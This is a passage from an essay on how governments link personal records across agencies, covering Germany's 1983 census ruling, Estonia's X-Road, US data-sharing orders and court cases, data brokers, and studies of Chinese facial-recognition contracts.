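Agencies continued to link their records after the data center was stopped. A 1968 magazine article had already pointed out that agencies able to match each other's files effectively had a data center. In 1982 the Census Bureau took information on small businesses from other agencies' records instead of mailing out four million questionnaires, which saved close to $70 million. That use was probably harmless, but it shows that Congress had put conditions on joining records without ending the practice.

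### The German census ruling

West Germany planned a census for 1983 that would ask everyone about their religion, work, housing and commute. The law allowed local authorities to check the answers against their residents' registers and correct any errors in them. Statistical offices could also pass individual answers, without names, to ministries and local governments.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the questions but struck down these transfers. The judges reasoned that the danger of a piece of data depends on what officials can link it to, so no data is insignificant once computers can combine it. People who expect the authorities to record their presence at a demonstration may stay at home. The court concluded that everyone has a right to "informational self-determination", which means that people should in principle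 decide how others use their personal data.

The court allowed the state to restrict this right, but only through a clear and proportionate law. If an agency makes people hand over data for a purpose such as taxation, the law must define that purpose precisely and protect the data from other uses, even when another agency asks for help. Census data can serve many statistical purposes, provided the statistical office keeps it confidential and makes it anonymous as soon as possible. The 1983 law combined statistical and administrative uses, so an answer given for statistics could have ended up in a register that many other offices consulted.

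The judges also favoured separation for a practical reason, because people who don't trust the statistical office may lie to it. But separation also has a drawback. The court accepted that the government had to question the whole population partly because getting the same facts from existing registers would have required linking them.

Germany held its census in 1987 under a revised law, which survived another constitutional challenge. According to *Privacy Law and History* (2013), published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the earlier ruling's principles went into Germany's data protection law in 1990 and later into the EU's 1995 directive, the forerunner of the GDPR.

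The separation has weakened since. In 1983 the judges said that a uniform personal identifier would help make it possible to compile profiles of citizens. A 2021 German law nevertheless makes the tax number a common identifier for dozens of public registers, with technical safeguards and a way for citizens to see data transfers. In 2023 the same court ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to search and link many databases at once. It found the laws too broad because they allowed police to analyse large amounts of data about people who had given no cause for suspicion. But it allowed such analysis under stricter conditions, and Hesse amended its law and kept its platform, which comes from the American company Palantir.

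The German court has therefore narrowed particular uses of the data over four decades, but hasn't kept the databases separate. A rule about transfers also wouldn't cover agencies that train a joint model on records they never exchange, as the American weapons laboratories have done.

### Estonia's logged links

Estonia has chosen to make linking easy and visible. Its agencies keep their own registers and have exchanged data since 2001 through a system called X-Road. When a benefits officer needs an applicant's address, the exchange works roughly like this:

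1. The benefits agency's server signs the request and sends it, encrypted, to the population register's server.
2. The register's server checks that the agency has permission for this kind of request.
3. It returns the address, and both servers keep a signed and time-stamped record of the exchange.

Estonia has no central database that holds everything, so a thief who breaks into one register doesn't automatically get the rest. The law discourages agencies from collecting data that another agency already has, so people fill in fewer forms. Many of the registers let citizens see which agencies have viewed their data, though the authorities can hide some queries, such as those in a criminal investigation.

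The design protects well against a curious official, who knows the log will record whose file they opened, but much less well against the government as a whole. Every register uses the same personal identity code, so a ministry with permission to query ten registers can assemble a profile in seconds. The main barrier is the list of permissions, and a parliamentary majority can change the law that governs it. In 2025 parliament passed a law that would have let the country's financial intelligence unit pool and analyse data from many sources. X-Road alone could not have prevented this pooling, but President Alar Karis refused to sign the law because he thought it breached the constitution.

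Dispersing data does not eliminate ordinary security failures either. In 2021 a hacker exploited a flaw in a government photo service and downloaded about 286,000 identity photos.

### The American order to remove "information silos"

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data with each other. *Executive Order 14243* (2025) requires agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, and to rescind or change guidance that impedes this access. It also calls for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even when a private company stores the data. These provisions apply only as far as existing law allows.

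The order's stated aims are to reduce duplication and to detect fraud and overpayments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Linking records can help. In January 2025 the Treasury reported that checking payments against Social Security's full list of deaths had prevented or recovered $31 million in five months. But a specific law had given the Treasury temporary access to that one list, so the example is better evidence for narrow links than for general access.

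POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, argues that the order goes against good data security practice, helps the government deport people at the expense of privacy, and isn't about efficiency. In December 2025 a Republican congresswoman introduced *H.R. 6749* (2025), a U.S. House bill to write the order into law.

Lawsuits over particular datasets soon followed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a case continued. After states sued over Medicaid records, a federal judge in California ruled in December 2025 that immigration authorities could receive basic details such as addresses, but not medical records. Courts have ruled most fully on data about voters' citizenship and taxpayers' addresses.

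#### Checking voters' citizenship

The Department of Homeland Security runs a system called SAVE, which Congress created in 1986 so agencies could check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. It mainly searched the department's own immigration records, one person at a time, and usually couldn't confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States. A second executive order in March 2025, on elections, required the department to help states check voters and the Social Security Administration to make its records available.

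The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an order of the federal appeals court in Washington, describes the enlarged system:

1. A state uploads names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers, for one voter or a whole list.
2. Homeland Security passes these to the Social Security Administration.
3. Social Security compares them with its own records and reports which details match, whether the person is a citizen, and whether the person has died.
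4. Homeland Security gives the state the result. If the system can't confirm that someone is a citizen, the state may have to ask that person for proof.

When a state supplies only part of a Social Security number and the Social Security Administration finds a match, the agency sends the full number to the Department of Homeland Security, which keeps it. Searches can therefore add to the data the department holds.

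The League of Women Voters, which sued with a privacy group and several individuals, says that Social Security doesn't consistently update its records when immigrants become citizens, so the system may flag legal voters. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that several states had already run their entire voter lists through the system, and that it had wrongly flagged some foreign-born citizens. The government says that states need to know who is eligible, and that federal law requires it to answer their requests.

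In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan threw out the enlarged system. She ruled that Congress had forbidden the government to centralise Americans' personal information and that the agencies knew this (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). On 4 September the appeals court refused to suspend her decision, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late.

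Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended it in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority relied on a 1996 immigration law under which no official may restrict the exchange of citizenship information with the department, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. They concluded that this probably overrides the Privacy Act and the confidentiality rules for Social Security records. Justice Jackson disagreed, arguing that the 1996 law stops officials from blocking disclosure but doesn't cancel other laws that forbid it.

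The order is provisional and lets the system run during the appeal. The majority also accepted that one plaintiff, a naturalised citizen in Louisiana, would probably have had to prove her citizenship again because Social Security's record was out of date. The majority decided that this was enough to let her group sue, but not enough to justify stopping the system.

#### Taxpayers' addresses

After the Watergate scandal exposed the misuse of tax files, the US Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing them with other agencies except under strict conditions. In July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people whom ICE suspected of living in the country illegally. The IRS had shared 47,289 records by the time a judge stopped it that November, according to Raymond (2026), in *IRS under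 Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*.

The law requires ICE to give a taxpayer's address when it asks the IRS for that person's records. The IRS's software accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even one that wasn't a real postal code. In September 2026 the appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld a preliminary injunction against the data sharing. Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the court found the arrangement likely to be illegal. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the practice "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". The government argued that the injunction hindered law enforcement, and she replied that this was a complaint for Congress.

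The two outcomes differ in large part because different laws applied. The tax law sets conditions for each disclosure, and the IRS clearly hadn't met them. For citizenship data, a later law had created an exception, which the Supreme Court read broadly. A single statute can therefore weaken the legal separation between databases, even if Congress didn't mean to create a national database when it passed the law.

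Governments can also check and share data faster than courts can rule on it. States had checked tens of millions of voters through SAVE before the first ruling against it, and the IRS shared its 47,289 records within about four months. A court can order an agency to stop using such records or delete them, but it can't easily find out what officials have already learned from them.

None of this needed advanced AI. The enlarged SAVE compares numbers, names and dates, which computers could do decades ago. AI would matter more if agencies combined these records with case notes, photographs and social media posts.

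### Buying what the law keeps apart

An agency that can't get records from another agency may be able to buy similar ones. Data brokers collect location histories from phone apps, along with purchases, addresses and other personal data, and sell them to companies and governments. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. American agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't cover data that anyone can buy.

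The Privacy Act does little to limit government use of data brokers, because it applies to records that an agency keeps and looks up by name or identifying number. An official who searches a broker's database without copying the data into a government system may fall outside the Act, and the broker has usually already linked records from different sources.

In a report released in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that data brokers sell sensitive information about nearly everyone, the kind that agencies could once get only through targeted surveillance. The same year, Homeland Security's inspector general found that three agencies in the department had bought phone location data without following its privacy rules. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate didn't vote on it.

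Scattering data among many companies doesn't stop an agency from buying it, and may help the agency. If one phone company held all location data, a judge or regulator could oversee that one company. When hundreds of apps sell to dozens of brokers, one person's refusal achieves little, and the agency can go to another seller. A limit on the agency would work better here than a limit on any one holder, because it would apply wherever the data came from.

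### From famous cases to Chinese contracts

These cases became well known because people fought over them in a legislature or a court. They leave out the many routine matching programmes that American agencies run without news coverage, and any mergers that secretive governments never publicised, so they can't show how often separation holds. There is also no comparison to isolate the effect of any one safeguard. Germany has had strong courts and a free press as well as its 1983 ruling, and any of these might explain why its government has not compiled files on all its citizens. The cases show only that courts can stop a particular transfer and that a government can often find another legal route to similar data.

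Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied companies that sell facial recognition to Chinese police. These companies often get access to police video, which they can use to train their algorithms. The researchers estimated how much video each local police force had from its surveillance cameras. They then compared how much new software companies produced before and after a contract, for police forces with many cameras and for those with few.

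Companies whose contracts gave access to more video later produced significantly more software for commercial customers, such as shops and banks. If the contracts had only brought money or prestige, the amount of video should have mattered less. These companies also developed more tools for storing and handling data, as one would expect if they had received a lot of it.

The contracts gave companies access to police video, which had been separate from the commercial market. Because data is non-rival, the police could share the video and still use it, and the companies could use what their algorithms learned from it in both police and commercial products. The state could therefore choose which companies got an advantage that their rivals couldn't buy.

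In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three researchers and Andrew Kao studied whether facial recognition helped police reduce protests. They combined nearly three million government contracts with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the months after unrest. To test its effect, the researchers used the weather, which influences whether people protest but has nothing to do with police budgets. Weather that normally brings protests brought fewer of them in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

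The companies gained too, releasing about 49 percent more software in the two years after a contract than before it and becoming more likely to export. Unrest led to purchases, which suppressed later unrest and helped the companies improve their products. The police could then buy the improved products. This is the clearest statistical evidence that a government's power over its population and a developer's lead over its rivals can grow together.

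The evidence counts new software but doesn't measure its quality. Places that bought more facial recognition may also have strengthened their police in other ways, which would make the technology look more effective than it was. The data predates today's language models, and facial recognition may depend on government data more than other kinds of AI do. Separating police video from commercial use might have slowed the companies, but only if the rule applied before training, because a company that returned the video at the end of its contract would still have the algorithm trained on it.
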